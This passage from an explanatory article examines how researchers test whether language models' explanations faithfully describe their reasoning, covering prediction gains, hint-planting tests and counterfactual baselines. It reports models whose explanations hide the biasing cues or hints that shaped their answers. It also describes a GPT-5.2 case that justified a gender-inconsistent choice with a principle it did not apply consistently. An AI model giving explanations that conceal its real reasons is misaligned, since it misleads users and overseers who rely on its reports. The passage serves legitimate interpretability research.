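If the explanation raises prediction accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Much of this gain doesn't depend on self-knowledge. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, about nine tenths of the gain remained. For the Claude models, it fell from 30.2% to 28.0%, and the largest fall in any family was 4.3 points. Self-explanations were still consistently better, which suggests some self-knowledge.

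In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the genders were swapped.

Good predictions don't prove that an explanation describes the calculation inside the model. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) similarly argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that earlier tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether its explanations are faithful to its inner workings.

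Another approach is to plant a hint that points to a particular answer and check whether the model's explanation cites it as a reason. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models' explanations could hide the influence of biasing cues, and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models' explanations also did not always mention the hints the models used. Mayne and colleagues argue that these tests are becoming less informative because newer models follow misleading hints less often.

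### What fails when harmless edits flip answers too

Yang and colleagues point out that tests of explanations also need a matched baseline. If other harmless adjectives in the same place flip a model's answers about as often as "Danish" does, the flips show that the answer was fragile, which the explanation left out, but they don't establish a hidden bias about Danish films.

The share of texts with an unfaithful explanation is then also hard to interpret. Atanasova and colleagues tried 16 random insertions per text and counted an explanation as unfaithful if even one caused an unexplained flip. If each harmless insertion had an independent 3% chance of flipping the answer, 39% of texts would have at least one flip, about as many as they found on SNLI. If two models explain themselves equally well, the test has more chances to find an unfaithful explanation from the one whose answers flip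 more easily.

Using probabilities instead of flips doesn't solve this. If any insertion in certain texts shifts the model's probabilities a lot, the correlation between those shifts and the words the model mentions will be low, even if the model accurately describes each word's role. The tester could first insert several neutral words at the same position and subtract their average shift from the tested word's shift. Edits the model writes to flip its own answer need a similar control. If equally large edits elsewhere in the text flip the answer just as often, a successful edit doesn't show that the model knew which words mattered.

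The nursing example is harder to dismiss, because GPT-3.5 preferred the woman both before and after the genders were swapped. Rewording alone gives no reason to expect that pattern, although the tester would need to see it in many such pairs. The gain in prediction also holds, since the predictors are tested on the same answers with and without the explanation. But random variation in those answers limits the possible gain to about 78% for Qwen3 32B, so a gain below 100% is not entirely due to flaws in the explanations.
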